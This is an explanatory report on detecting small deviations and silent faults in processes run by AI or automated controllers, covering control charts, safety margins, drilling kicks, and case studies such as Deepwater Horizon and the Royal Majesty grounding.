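The cumulative sum has no advantage for large shifts but detects small ones more than four times as fast. A version designed for half-point shifts would detect them in about 29 readings, about three times the 10 needed for a 1-point shift. The ratio is lower than the four given by the inverse-square rule because that rule is accurate only when false alarms are rare.

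The cumulative sum's advantage grows if the company wants fewer false alarms. To give only one a month, the ordinary chart needs limits at about 4.2 standard deviations, and would then take about 1,600 readings, more than a day, to signal a 1-point shift. The cumulative sum would take about 20 readings. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) recounts that Moustakides proved in 1986 that the cumulative sum is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. The proof assumes that the designer knows how the readings behave before and after the change, but for an AI fault that nobody has foreseen, the designer has to guess the size of the shift.

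An operator who reacts only when a single reading looks odd works much like the ordinary chart. An operator who studies a graph of the last hour may do better, because they can average the readings by eye.

### Sudden steps and slow drifts

The shifts so far have been sudden, but a model that deteriorates or a sensor that drifts produces a gradual change. The ordinary control chart copes with this surprisingly well:

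| Rise in level | Average time until the chart signals | Level by then | Time until 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a minute | 3 minutes | About 53% | 30 minutes |
| 0.1 points a minute | 18 minutes | About 52% | 5 hours |
| 0.01 points a minute | 90 minutes | About 51% | 50 hours |

A slower drift takes longer to detect, but the time before the vessel becomes unsafe grows much faster than the detection delay, so slow drifts are safer by this measure.

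However, an operator may compare the level with what the screen showed an hour ago, rather than with 50% as the chart always does. In the slowest case, the level rises by 0.6 points in that hour, which is less than the noise in a single reading. An hour later, the operator starts again from the higher level. If an operator's idea of normal moves with the process, a drift can go unnoticed almost indefinitely. The same can happen with software that learns what is normal from recent data.

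### What experiments on people show

In *A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks*, Gai and Curry (1976) described the observer as an estimator followed by a decision rule. The estimator, a standard algorithm called a Kalman filter, predicts each reading from the earlier ones. The decision rule works something like a cumulative-sum chart. It adds up the differences between predictions and readings, and the observer reports a failure once the total is large enough.

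In his thesis, Gai tested the model on people who watched a randomly varying signal for a failure, which changed the signal either at once (a step) or gradually (a ramp). He found that the model predicted their performance effectively when the signal was "well behaved". He then applied it to a more complicated task, monitoring simulated automatic landings for instrument failures, and its predictions again fitted the data well. The evidence comes from few people, some of whom worked in the same laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

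Under the model, drifts should be hard to detect because the differences between predicted and actual readings start close to zero, whereas a step makes them large at once. The estimator also updates its predictions with every reading, so it can partly follow a slow drift and keep the differences small.

Gai found that when successive observations were related, people strongly tended to repeat their last decision, even if it was wrong. This habit could also delay detection, because an operator who has accepted 51% as normal may accept 51.5% half an hour later.

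In *Deferred decision in human signal detection*, Swets and Birdsall let observers decide how many observations to make before answering. The observers seemed able to combine the evidence optimally, but some common training procedures led them to combine it less efficiently.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment on how far an automated aid has to deteriorate before people report it. The researchers analysed data from 60 people who inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the aid's help. The aid was initially right 75% of the time in some scenarios and 90% in others, and every participant worked through both kinds. After a training phase, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked its individual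 outputs over 100 trials and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable.

Tan and colleagues calculated how large a fall would have a 50% chance of being reported. After 20 trials, it was 16 to 18 percentage points, an extrapolation, since the largest fall they tested was 10 points. After 100 trials, people needed a larger fall before they reported the better aid, with 4.6 points for the aid that started at 90% and 2.5 points for the one that started at 75%.

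It would be easy to conclude that a reliable aid makes people worse at noticing its decline, but the false alarms suggest otherwise. The fitted model implies these chances of a report within 100 trials for a typical participant:

| Initial reliability | No fall (false alarm) | Fall of 5 points (hit) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% |

With the better aid, participants caught somewhat fewer real declines and raised far fewer false alarms. They were more cautious, but also better at telling a real decline from chance, partly because the number of errors varies less by chance when an aid is more reliable. Over 100 trials, a 5-point fall in reliability raises the expected number of errors from 10 to 15 for the better aid and from 25 to 30 for the other. Both increases are 5 errors, but the increase is easier to detect with the better aid because there is less chance variation.

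In a plant, an operator who trusts a reliable AI controller will probably wait for stronger evidence before reporting a problem, and that delay can do harm. The participants also had an easier task than an operator does, because they knew the aid might deteriorate, they could check its outputs one at a time, and the test was too short for their attention to decline as it might over hours of uneventful watching.

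### How a controller hides a fault

An automatic controller that holds a value at its target also removes the deviation an operator might have noticed. Suppose an ordinary controller keeps the liquid in a vessel at a set level by adjusting the outlet valve, while an AI system decides how much liquid to send in. The inflow is 500 litres a minute, and the valve has to be 60% open to let the same amount out. If flow is proportional to the opening, the valve can pass at most 833 litres a minute. A fault makes the AI system raise the inflow by 50 litres a minute every day.

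| Day | Inflow, litres a minute | Valve opening | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 650 | 78% | 50% |
| 6 | 800 | 96% | 50% |
| 7 | 850 | 100% | Rises by 1 point every 6 minutes |

The level shows no sign of the fault for six days. On the seventh, the valve cannot open any further and the level starts to rise, reaching 80% in three hours. Before then, neither a cumulative-sum chart of the level nor a mass balance would reveal the fault, because the level has no deviations to accumulate and inflow matches outflow.

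The fault does show in the inflow and in the valve position, which moves by 36 percentage points in six days. But the valve moves only 3 points in each 12-hour shift, and an operator may regard this as normal control. Meanwhile, the plant becomes less able to absorb other disturbances. The valve could handle an extra 333 litres a minute on day 0 but only 33 by day 6, although the level looks the same.

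Researchers often study this effect on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with a reactor and four other main units. Downs and Vogel introduced it in 1993, and it has become a standard test for fault detection software. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes the simulated faults by how well the plant's controllers compensate for them. The controllers compensate for some faults so well that the state of the process hardly changes. Other faults disturb the process for a while before the controllers bring at least part of it back to normal. There are also faults that the controllers can't correct, so an operator has to intervene.

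When controllers partly correct a fault, an operator may have only a limited time to notice it. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) describes a disturbance after which the separator temperature returned to normal in about 10 hours. An operator who started work after that would see a normal temperature, even if the cause of the disturbance was still present.

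### Faults that defeat statistical monitors

Three of the plant's faults are notoriously hard to detect. Fault 3 is a sudden change in the temperature of feed D, fault 9 is a random variation in the same temperature, and fault 15 is a sticking valve for the condenser's cooling water. Earlier researchers concluded that the data contained too little information to detect these faults, because neither the averages nor the variation of the measurements changed observably. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) leaves them out, following what it calls the common rule.

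Newer methods have made little progress. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) compares a new neural network with seven other methods, all of which learn normal behaviour and flag readings that don't fit. Fault 6, the complete loss of a feed, is included here for comparison.

| Fault | Faulty readings flagged by the seven other methods | Faulty readings flagged by the new method | Normal readings flagged by the new method |
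|---|---|---|---|
| 3: feed D temperature, step | 3% to 14% | 18% | 13% |
| 9: feed D temperature, random | 2% to 11% | 17% | 5% |
| 15: sticking cooling valve | 5% to 14% | 22% | 5% |
| 6: loss of feed A | 99% to 100% | 100% | 3% |

The hit rates mean little unless they are compared with the false alarm rates. The new method flagged 18% of the readings after fault 3 began, but it also flagged 13% of the normal readings, so its signals were weak evidence of a fault. Another method flagged 11% of the readings during fault 9 and 21% of the normal ones, so its signals were misleading.

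*Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. The measure is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen faulty stretch of data higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It was 0.500 for fault 3, 0.537 for fault 9 and 0.519 for fault 15.

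The same monitor scored only 0.515 on fault 4, a change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, although several methods in the other comparison flagged over 99% of the readings during that fault. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) explains that the control system compensates for fault 4 by moving the cooling valve. The lasting sign of the fault is therefore a valve that stays in a new position. Ammar Khodja and colleagues subtract the average of each stretch of data before the monitor analyses it, which probably removes this sign, because a valve that has settled in its new position looks normal when compared only with readings from the same stretch. An operator who compares the current readings only with those from the last hour can miss the change for the same reason.

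Fault 5 is a change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water. Six of the eight methods in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* flagged only 27% to 37% of the readings after it began, or about 11 to 15 of the 40 hours it lasted. This would happen if the controllers brought most measurements back to normal within that time. But the other two methods flagged nearly every reading to the end, so some sign of the fault must have remained in the data.

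Failing to detect a fault isn't always dangerous. If the controllers fully compensate for a warmer feed, the plant may run safely as long as they have spare capacity. Whether a fault can be detected also depends on the measurements and the detection method. The plant's 52 variables don't include the temperature of feed D, so monitoring methods can detect faults 3 and 9 only through their faint effects on other variables. A temperature sensor in that pipe could make fault 3 obvious.

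Methods that allow for curved relationships between the measurements can also help. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) simulated weakened versions of faults 3, 4 and 9 in one of ten copies of the plant. These methods did better than a standard method based on linear relationships, which missed all of the faults.

These results come from simulations of equipment faults that involved no human operators. But automated monitors work without fatigue and can process dozens of variables at once, so if they can't find a fault in the data, a company has little reason to expect an operator with the same data to find it. Published averages of monitors' performance can also mislead. Ammar Khodja and colleagues report an average score of 0.772 over all 20 faults they tested and 0.816 without faults 3, 9 and 15, so a company buying a monitor should ask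 which faults the supplier left out of its average.

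## What happens when the safety margin is also small?

An unnoticed small deviation does no harm if the process can absorb it. If a vessel's level is normally 50% and the danger begins at 80%, an unnoticed rise of 3 points hardly matters. If the company runs the same vessel at 76%, that rise uses up three-quarters of the margin. Markussen and colleagues are concerned about small deviations combined with small margins because the process may become unsafe before the deviation stands out from ordinary variation.

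### How much time a margin leaves

If a deviation grows at a steady rate, the time left once it becomes visible is:

time left = (margin − smallest visible deviation) / rate of drift − delay of the correction

A smaller safety margin leaves the operator less time to respond. Suppose the level in the vessel drifts upwards by 0.1 points a minute, and the deviation becomes visible at 3 points, which is three times the standard deviation of the readings. A correction takes 2 minutes to work. With a margin of 30 points, the operator has (30 − 3)/0.1 − 2 = 268 minutes to respond, and with a margin of 4 points, (4 − 3)/0.1 − 2 = 8 minutes.

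The table adds the share of operators who would respond too late, using the response times assumed earlier for the vessel.

| Margin | Time left | Responses that come too late |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 268 minutes | Practically none |
| 10 points | 68 minutes | Practically none |
| 5 points | 18 minutes | 2% |
| 4 points | 8 minutes | 22% |
| 3.5 points | 3 minutes | 80% |
| 3 points | None | All |

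At this rate of drift, cutting the margin from 30 points to 10 barely changes the operator's chance of detecting the drift in time, but cutting it from 5 points to 3.5 leaves the operator little chance. A company that has narrowed a margin several times without trouble may therefore get no warning that the next cut is dangerous.

If the level rises by 3 points a minute, a margin of 4 points is gone in 80 seconds. A correction takes 2 minutes, so even an operator who acted the moment the fault began would be too late, and no training or display could help.

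Making a deviation visible one point earlier helps as much as widening the margin by one point, because the time left depends on the difference between the margin and the size at which the deviation becomes visible. With a margin of 4 points, if a cumulative-sum chart made the slow drift visible at 2 points instead of 3, the time left would rise from 8 minutes to 18.

### Why plants run close to their limits

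The most profitable value of a process variable is often the highest or lowest value allowed. For example, if a furnace makes more product at higher temperatures, it earns the most at the highest temperature its tubes can withstand. Engineers call such a limit an active constraint. According to *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026), keeping a process at its active constraints is usually the most important part of running it economically. The paper cites work from 1970 for this, so the incentive to operate at limits is much older than AI.

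Some active constraints concern product quality, not safety. A distillation column that makes its product purer than customers require wastes steam. If it runs closer to the required purity, a small error produces substandard product rather than an accident.

No controller can hold a value exactly at a limit, so engineers leave a gap, called a back-off. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) lists reasons for the back-off, including disturbances, differences between the controller's model and the real plant, and errors in estimating the plant's current state. A wider back-off costs more money but makes the process cross the limit less often. *MPC Controller Tuning using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2020) tuned the back-off for water storage in a simulated heating and cooling plant to minimize annual cost.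 According to that paper, violations may rise dramatically if the back-off is too small.

In a simulation in *Sensitivity-based dynamic performance assessment for model predictive control with Gaussian noise* (2022), the most profitable operating point lay exactly on the lower limits of two variables. When these limits were raised by three standard deviations, about 0.1% of one variable's values and 0.2% of the other's fell below the original limits, close to the theoretical predictions.

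A back-off chosen this way protects against ordinary variation but leaves operators no time to catch a silent fault. If the back-off is three standard deviations and operators can't see a deviation until it reaches three standard deviations, they see it just as the process reaches the limit.

Suppose the company instead keeps the vessel's level six standard deviations, or 6 points, below the limit. At a drift of 0.1 points a minute, the operator has 28 minutes. Then a better sensor and steadier control halve the ordinary variation in the readings, so a deviation becomes visible at 1.5 points. If the company leaves the level where it is, the operator's time rises to 43 minutes. If it raises the level until the gap is again six standard deviations, now 3 points, the time falls to 13 minutes. Random variation is still no more likely to carry the level over the limit, but the operator has lost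 more than half of the original 28 minutes.

### What AI optimisers do in real plants

Suppliers of AI optimisers describe moving plants closer to their limits. Imubit's *Seven operational excellence gains from closed-loop AI in oil and gas* claims that moving a unit closer to its constraints raises throughput, and that operators who run it manually "keep a wide cushion from its limits". Tan (2026), in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control*, describes the company's AI agents as maximising an economic goal, such as profit margin, within safety and equipment constraints. The agents calculate new settings every few minutes.

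Imubit also claims that its model predicts where the unit is heading, so it can show that the unit is approaching a high-pressure limit before an alarm sounds. Both claims may be true, since the same system can run a unit closer to a limit and give earlier warning of it. But a plant can't tell from either claim whether its operators end up with more time to respond or less.

The ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has one of the longest records of AI control. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), produced with support from the supplier, Yokogawa, reports that AI took over two distillation column valves that operators had been adjusting about every 15 minutes. The AI first ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or substandard product, and has been in routine use for more than four years. Steam use fell by about 40% compared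 with manual control. The aim was to recover more waste heat while keeping the column's level stable, so the saving did not necessarily come from a smaller safety margin. The AI worked within rule-based limits, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active.

This kind of AI has a known difficulty staying within limits. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports that DeepMind and Google's system saved about 9% and 13% of energy at two facilities, and lists constraint satisfaction among the challenges. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a process stays within its limits, according to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025). Methods that add constraints mostly satisfy them on average, but plants typically need them satisfied at every moment. A controller that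 kept the vessel below 80% only on average could let it overflow on some days if the level was low enough on others.

Theory and the suppliers' own accounts give good reason to expect AI to move plants towards some of their limits, but they don't establish how often those are safety limits. A company can check this at its own plant by recording how close the plant runs to each safety limit before and after it installs an optimiser.

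### Why an earlier alarm is not a simple solution

An alarm closer to normal operation gives the operator more time, but ordinary variation sets it off more often. If the vessel runs at 76% and the level drifts up by 0.1 points a minute, the choices are:

| Alarm limit | False alarms in a 12-hour shift | Time left when the level reaches the alarm limit |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 114 | 28 minutes |
| 78% | 16 | 18 minutes |
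| 79% | 1 | 8 minutes |
| 79.5% | 1 in every 6 shifts | 3 minutes |

If the level were at 50%, the company would not face this choice. It could set the alarm at 56%, have practically no false alarms and still leave the operator almost four hours to respond.

Engineers can reduce false alarms with a delay timer, which triggers the alarm only after several readings in a row have passed the limit. Requiring two consecutive readings above 78% cuts false alarms from 16 a shift to about one every three shifts, provided the errors in successive readings are independent. It also delays real alarms by at least one minute. That delay is worth accepting when the level drifts slowly, but when the level rises 3 points a minute, it uses up most of the 80 seconds the level takes to cross the whole margin.

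### The pressure window in drilling

Drilling crews often have to work with small safety margins because the margins depend on the rock. They fill the well with a heavy fluid called mud, whose weight holds back the oil, gas and water in the surrounding rock. If the mud's pressure is too low, these fluids flow into the well, which is called a kick, and if it is too high, the mud can fracture the rock. The safe range between these pressures is called the pressure window.

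When the mud is not moving, its pressure at the bottom of the well is its density times gravitational acceleration times the vertical depth. At 4,000 metres, mud with a density of 1,500 kilograms per cubic metre exerts about 589 bar, so a 1% error in the density changes the pressure by about 6 bar. If the window is 20 bar wide, the best the crew can do is aim for the middle, which leaves 10 bar on each side, and that error would use up more than half of the margin. The company could always lower the level in the vessel to gain safety, but in a well, moving away from one limit means moving towards the other.

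*DataDRILL* (2024) contains data from a simulated kick in which the drill reached a rock layer with a pressure of 8,223 psi (567 bar) while the mud exerted only 7,006 psi (483 bar). The volume of mud in the surface tanks rose significantly, but the gap of 84 bar was large. If an AI system misjudged the right mud density by 1%, the first signs could be much fainter.

Crews look for an inflow, or kick, by comparing the mass of mud that goes into the well with the mass that comes out. An unexplained rise in the tank level or the outflow suggests a kick. When the pumps stop, the outflow should stop within a few minutes. Pressure in the drill pipe is harder to interpret. It usually falls when light oil or gas enters the well, but it sometimes rises, and a hole in the pipe can also make it fall.

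An early inflow can be tiny compared with the flow of circulating mud. According to Hart Energy, a system from Transocean and Enhanced Drilling detected gains and losses of 10 litres a minute within two minutes, while the pumps moved 6,000 litres a minute. The 2020 test was onshore but simulated the rise and fall of a floating rig. A driller relying on ordinary flow readings would notice only a much larger inflow.

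The formula for a steady drift can be too optimistic here, because gas that enters a well makes the column of fluid lighter, which lowers the pressure at the bottom and lets in more gas. In a simulation in *Boundary Control and Estimation for Under-Balanced Drilling with Uncertain Reservoir Parameters* (2021), the pressure at the bottom dropped by about 30 bar before an automatic controller took over. The simulation covers a type of drilling in which crews deliberately keep the pressure low, but in any well, a crew that extrapolates from the first few minutes of a gas kick may expect more time than it has.

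### The signs missed on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. AI was not involved. The crew was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well temporarily and replacing heavy mud with lighter seawater in the riser, the pipe between the seabed and the rig. This deliberately removed much of the pressure holding back the oil and gas and left only the cement at the bottom of the well to keep them out, but the cement had failed. A test earlier that day had shown 1,400 psi on the drill pipe and zero on the kill line, a second pipe into the well. These readings contradicted each other, but the crew accepted an explanation for the difference and treated the test as a success.

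By about 8:50 p.m., the mud and seawater no longer balanced the pressure in the rock, and oil and gas began to enter the well.

| Time | Sign | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 9:01 to 9:08 p.m. | Drill pipe pressure rose by about 100 psi (7 bar) at a constant pump rate, when it should have fallen | Continued |
| 9:08 p.m. | Mud kept flowing out for about a minute longer than usual after the pumps stopped | Checked a camera and concluded that there was no flow |
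| 9:08 to 9:14 p.m. | Drill pipe pressure rose by about 250 psi with the pumps off | Restarted the pumps |
| 9:27 p.m. | The kill line showed about 800 psi and the drill pipe about 2,500 psi | Stopped the pumps at 9:30 to investigate |
| 9:30 to 9:35 p.m. | Drill pipe pressure rose by about 550 psi with the pumps off | Opened a valve to release the pressure |
| 9:38 p.m. | Drill pipe pressure rose by about 600 psi after the crew closed the valve | Kept investigating |
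| 9:40 to 9:43 p.m. | Mud overflowed onto the rig floor | Began closing the well at 9:41 |

The first explosion came at 9:49 p.m.

The first rise, of 100 psi, would have looked slight on a screen of trend lines, although it was clearer in the numbers. The worker assigned to watch the data took a break of about 10 minutes around 9 p.m. He later reviewed the record and saw nothing wrong.

The crew's other work also hid the inflow. Moving cranes probably made the rig sway, which disturbed the flow readings. At 8:59 p.m., the crew slowed the pumps, which should have reduced the outflow. But they also emptied a small tank, and its fluid ran past the flow meter and raised the reading. From about 9:10 p.m., the crew sent the returning fluid overboard, so it bypassed the tanks, the gas sensors and one of the two flow meters. In the formula, the smallest visible deviation was growing while the margin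 disappeared.

Alarms didn't compensate for this. The driller had to set the alarm limits by hand, and drillers typically set none for flow because the pumps start and stop so often that the alarms would keep sounding.

But the size of the deviations explains only the first half hour. By 9:30 p.m. the crew had noticed something was wrong, and they still had time to close the well because the oil and gas had not yet reached the riser. The driller and his supervisor watched the pressure climb with the pumps off, which meant fluid was moving in the well. They apparently never made the simplest check, looking directly for flow. An investigator for Transocean, which owned the rig, later called the readings a confusing signal that took months to explain. The crew also believed the cement had passed its test, so they had reason to think the well was sealed. A wider margin or a sharper display would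 have given them an earlier sign, but they might have found a harmless explanation for that too.

### Automated drilling and inflow detection since 2025

Companies now automate parts of drilling where the pressure window matters. *Drilling automation can now integrate predictive intelligence for faster decision making* (Welmer, 2026) describes a system that Equinor used in 2025 and calls it the world's first automated on-bottom drilling system. Welmer is chief technology officer of Sekal, which supplied part of the system. The system continuously recalculates the well's limits from physical models and live data, then brings the drilling "as close as possible to the operational limits without exceeding them". A protective function is meant to act automatically if a value passes a set threshold before reaching a limit.

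One of Welmer's examples is a well at the Troll field, where the system controlled how fast the crew moved pipe in and out. Lowering pipe raises the pressure and lifting pipe reduces it, so moving pipe too fast can push the pressure out of the window. The actual speed was 96% of the modelled limit, and Welmer reports a record time. A 4% gap is safe only if the model is accurate. If the model put the limit 5% too high, 96% of the modelled limit would be 101% of the real one, and neither the speed nor its distance from the displayed limit would look abnormal.

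In another of his examples, a crew dealt successfully with a slow drift. Pressure losses in a steeply angled well rose steadily over several hours, which suggested that crushed rock was building up. The crew discussed it, tried a remedy in a simulation and then rotated the pipe faster for 15 to 20 minutes. The equivalent density of the circulating mud, which includes the effect of friction, fell from 1.482 to 1.466 times that of water. At a vertical depth of 3,000 metres, that would be a drop of nearly 5 bar. The crew had hours to work out the problem and a model that let them interpret a 1% change.

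Detecting an inflow into a well (a kick) quickly without constant false alarms remains difficult. *Kick-prediction framework predicts offshore loss of well control* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2026) describes a system that Louisiana State University developed with two companies. Researchers injected gas at the bottom of a test well 1,574 metres deep. A method that compares measurements with a physical model detected the gas after 10 minutes but later raised several false alarms. A second method, which looks for sudden changes in the data, responded strongly, but its confidence peaked only about 50 minutes after the injection began. The combined system, which also used fibre-optic sensors along the well, detected the gas with far fewer false alarms. It also detected every kick in 19 further scenarios drawn from old experiments and a simulator.

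Combining several kinds of evidence therefore partly eases the trade-off between late and false alarms. Ten minutes may still be too long in a well with a narrow window. The researchers also knew when the gas would arrive, which a crew would not know.

Machine-learning warnings can also come too late to be useful. *Early signs of stuck pipe detection based on Crossformer* (2025) reports warnings 23.6 minutes before one pipe became stuck and 4.67 minutes before another. With the response times assumed for the vessel, almost every operator would react in time to the first warning, but fewer than half would react in time to the second.

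The Louisiana system only advises the crew. *Evaluation of Automated Well Safety and Early Kick Detection Technologies* (2015), a study for the US offshore regulator, BSEE, already described systems that detect an inflow and raise the pressure automatically. But in a 2024 survey reported by Oil & Gas Journal, only 28% of the drilling professionals who responded had access to any automated response to a well-control event.

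## What if the operator's readings come from the same faulty source?

Mass balances, control charts and alarms all depend on roughly correct readings. If one faulty sensor, network or program supplies both the AI and the operator's screen, the operator sees the same wrong number the AI acted on, so the AI's action looks right. Even an operator who understands the process very well would then be reasoning from false information.

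Engineers call this a common cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate protections at once. Markussen and colleagues argue that process measurements alone can't reveal every unsafe state because of such failures. Norwegian rules require companies to design facilities so that a single fault doesn't lead to unacceptable consequences. That is hard if the operator is the main safeguard against the AI's mistakes and both depend on the same sensor.

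Even a small share of common faults can make the AI's and the operator's readings much more likely to be wrong at the same time. Suppose a vessel has two level gauges, one for the AI and one for the operator, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are wrong 0.01% of the time. If 10% of each gauge's failures come from a shared cause, such as a common power supply, both are wrong about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times as often. Eliminating all the faults that aren't shared would only reduce that figure to 0.1%.

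### A shared sensor, shared processing or a shared display

Suppose the vessel has only one level sensor, and its reading drifts low by 1 percentage point an hour. The controller adjusts the valve to keep the reading at 50%, so the true level rises by 1 point an hour. After 30 hours the true level is 80%, but the screen has shown 50% the whole time.

A mass balance would probably not reveal this. The extra liquid is 100 litres an hour, or less than 2 litres a minute, compared with an inflow of 500 litres a minute. If the flow meters are accurate to 1%, each could be off by 5 litres a minute, which is enough to hide the difference. A balance could have exposed the false reading at Texas City because the mismatch there was much larger.

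An independent check on the liquid level in a vessel would be a second gauge that has its own connection to the vessel and works on a different principle. If both gauges calculate the level from the pressure at the bottom, both will read low when the liquid is lighter than the engineers assumed. A float would be much less affected.

The sensor can also be right while something between it and the screen fails. Suppose the plant's network stops passing on new data, and the software keeps using the last values it received, such as a level of 50% and an inflow and outflow of 500 litres a minute each. These values are consistent with each other, so a mass balance would show no error, however fast the real level was rising. An operator might notice that the readings have stopped varying, but this would be harder to notice if the software smooths the curves.

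A backup computer doesn't help if it runs the same program on the same inputs, because an input that triggers a fault in one will trigger it in the other. Markussen and colleagues point out that suppliers are fairly free to choose processors, operating systems and communication protocols for functions that don't have to meet the strict safety standards. Products from different suppliers may therefore contain the same faulty component. Havtil wants detection to be "entirely independent of the same software". That could mean an indicator wired directly to its own sensor on the vessel, or a colleague who reads a gauge there.

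With a shared display, a correct reading may exist somewhere in the plant, but the operator sees a version that the AI has processed. For example, the AI might estimate the level from flows and pressures, and the screen might plot this estimate instead of the sensor's reading. If the AI's model of the vessel is wrong, the valve setting and the screen will be wrong in the same way. An operator who reads only an AI-written summary of the last hour has the same problem. A simple independent check is to show the raw reading, labelled with its source and time, on a screen that the AI can't alter. But the operator still has to look at that reading, and has little reason to when the main screen shows a clear picture.

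### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship had conventional automation, not AI. Its autopilot followed a programmed route from Bermuda to Boston, using positions from a GPS receiver.

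The cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The receiver first lost the satellite signal about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda on 9 June, and lost it for good at about 1:12 p.m. It then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and compass heading. These estimates didn't allow for wind or current, which pushed the ship west-southwest by an average of half a nautical mile an hour, roughly the effect of steering 2 degrees off course. The ship ran aground at 10:25 p.m. the next day, 33 hours after the final loss of signal.

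The receiver's warning was a one-second series of chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small display in the chart room, behind the main console. The installer had not connected the external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark, so the autopilot treated the estimates as satellite positions.

The autopilot had its own safeguard. It calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if the result differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed data, the two positions were practically identical and the alarm did not sound. The alarm had usually sounded during earlier GPS problems, so the officers probably saw no reason to suspect the GPS.

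They had several other ways to check the ship's position, but the ones they relied on used the same receiver:

| Check | Where the information came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a wrong position | GPS receiver and autopilot, with the same compass and speed data | It never sounded |
| Hourly positions on a paper chart | GPS receiver | They matched the planned route |
| Map on the radar screen | GPS receiver, through the autopilot | It showed the ship within 200 metres of its route |
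| Loran-C, a radio navigation system | Transmitters on land | It was correct at the grounding, but nobody compared it properly |
| Depth sounder | Depth of the water under the ship | Its alarm was set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |
| Buoys, lights and the colour of the water | Radar and lookouts | Officers misidentified or ignored them |

The captain required the officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots were not an independent check. Comparing the GPS position with Loran-C would have been one. The two systems normally agreed to within a mile near Bermuda and about 500 metres near the US coast, so a steadily growing gap between them should have been noticeable after a few hours.

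The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems' positions at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. on the second day and found a difference of about a mile. If the ship had drifted steadily, it would already have been about 14 miles off course. The NTSB found no evidence that Loran-C had malfunctioned, and concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems. It also estimated that a correctly set depth alarm might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

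The false position also affected how the officers interpreted independent evidence. At about 6:45 p.m., the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where and when he expected the one at the entrance to the shipping lanes. It was probably another buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. The officer on the next watch never saw the second buoy on the route but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on course. He then took no action when lookouts reported red lights that aren't normally visible from the lanes and, later, blue and white water ahead. The master was right to ask about the buoys, but the answers he received depended on the GPS.

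In *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, Wen (2023) argues, from brainstorming and a literature review, that sensors give automated systems limited and sometimes biased data, whereas people can draw on other sources. Having other sources isn't enough, as the Royal Majesty case shows. The officers had a second navigation system, a depth sounder and lookouts, but the GPS had worked well for about three years, which may have convinced them that they no longer needed a second source.

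### Checking the AI's result before acting on it

Markussen and colleagues describe two kinds of independent check. Sometimes operators can compare the AI's result with one from a non-AI tool before acting on the AI's result. In other cases, they can only observe the process afterwards.

For the outlet valve in the earlier example, a conventional calculation gives an opening of 60% at an inflow of 500 litres a minute. If an AI adviser recommends 48%, the operator can see the disagreement and leave the valve as it is. Nothing in the vessel has changed yet, so the check doesn't use up any of the safety margin.

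The comparison fails if both tools use the same wrong data. If the flow meter shows 400 litres a minute when 500 are arriving, the conventional calculation also gives 48%. The operator sets the valve to 48%, and the level rises by 1 point a minute. The agreement may even do harm by giving the operator a reason to stop checking. The second tool needs its own measurement of the inflow to catch this error.

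Separate measurements don't help if the tools share a wrong assumption. For example, if engineers fitted both tools to the same plant records from before the valve became partly blocked, both will recommend too small an opening. Outdated models are a recognised problem. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance on AI in industrial control from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in six other countries, lists process models that drift over time among the significant risks.

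Small errors can also pass the comparison. A company buys an AI adviser because it expects better settings than the conventional ones, so its operators have to accept some difference between the two. If they accept differences of up to 5 percentage points in the valve opening, they will accept an AI error of 4 points. If that error makes the opening too small, the vessel retains about 33 litres a minute too much, and its level rises from 50% to 80% in 90 minutes. A stricter limit would catch this error but also reject some recommendations that are better than the conventional settings.

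When the tools disagree, the operator may not know which one is wrong. Keeping the current setting is reasonable if the process is steady, but not if the inflow has just doubled. If the AI moves the valve itself every few seconds, no one has time to compare the tools before each move.

### Observing the process and taking over

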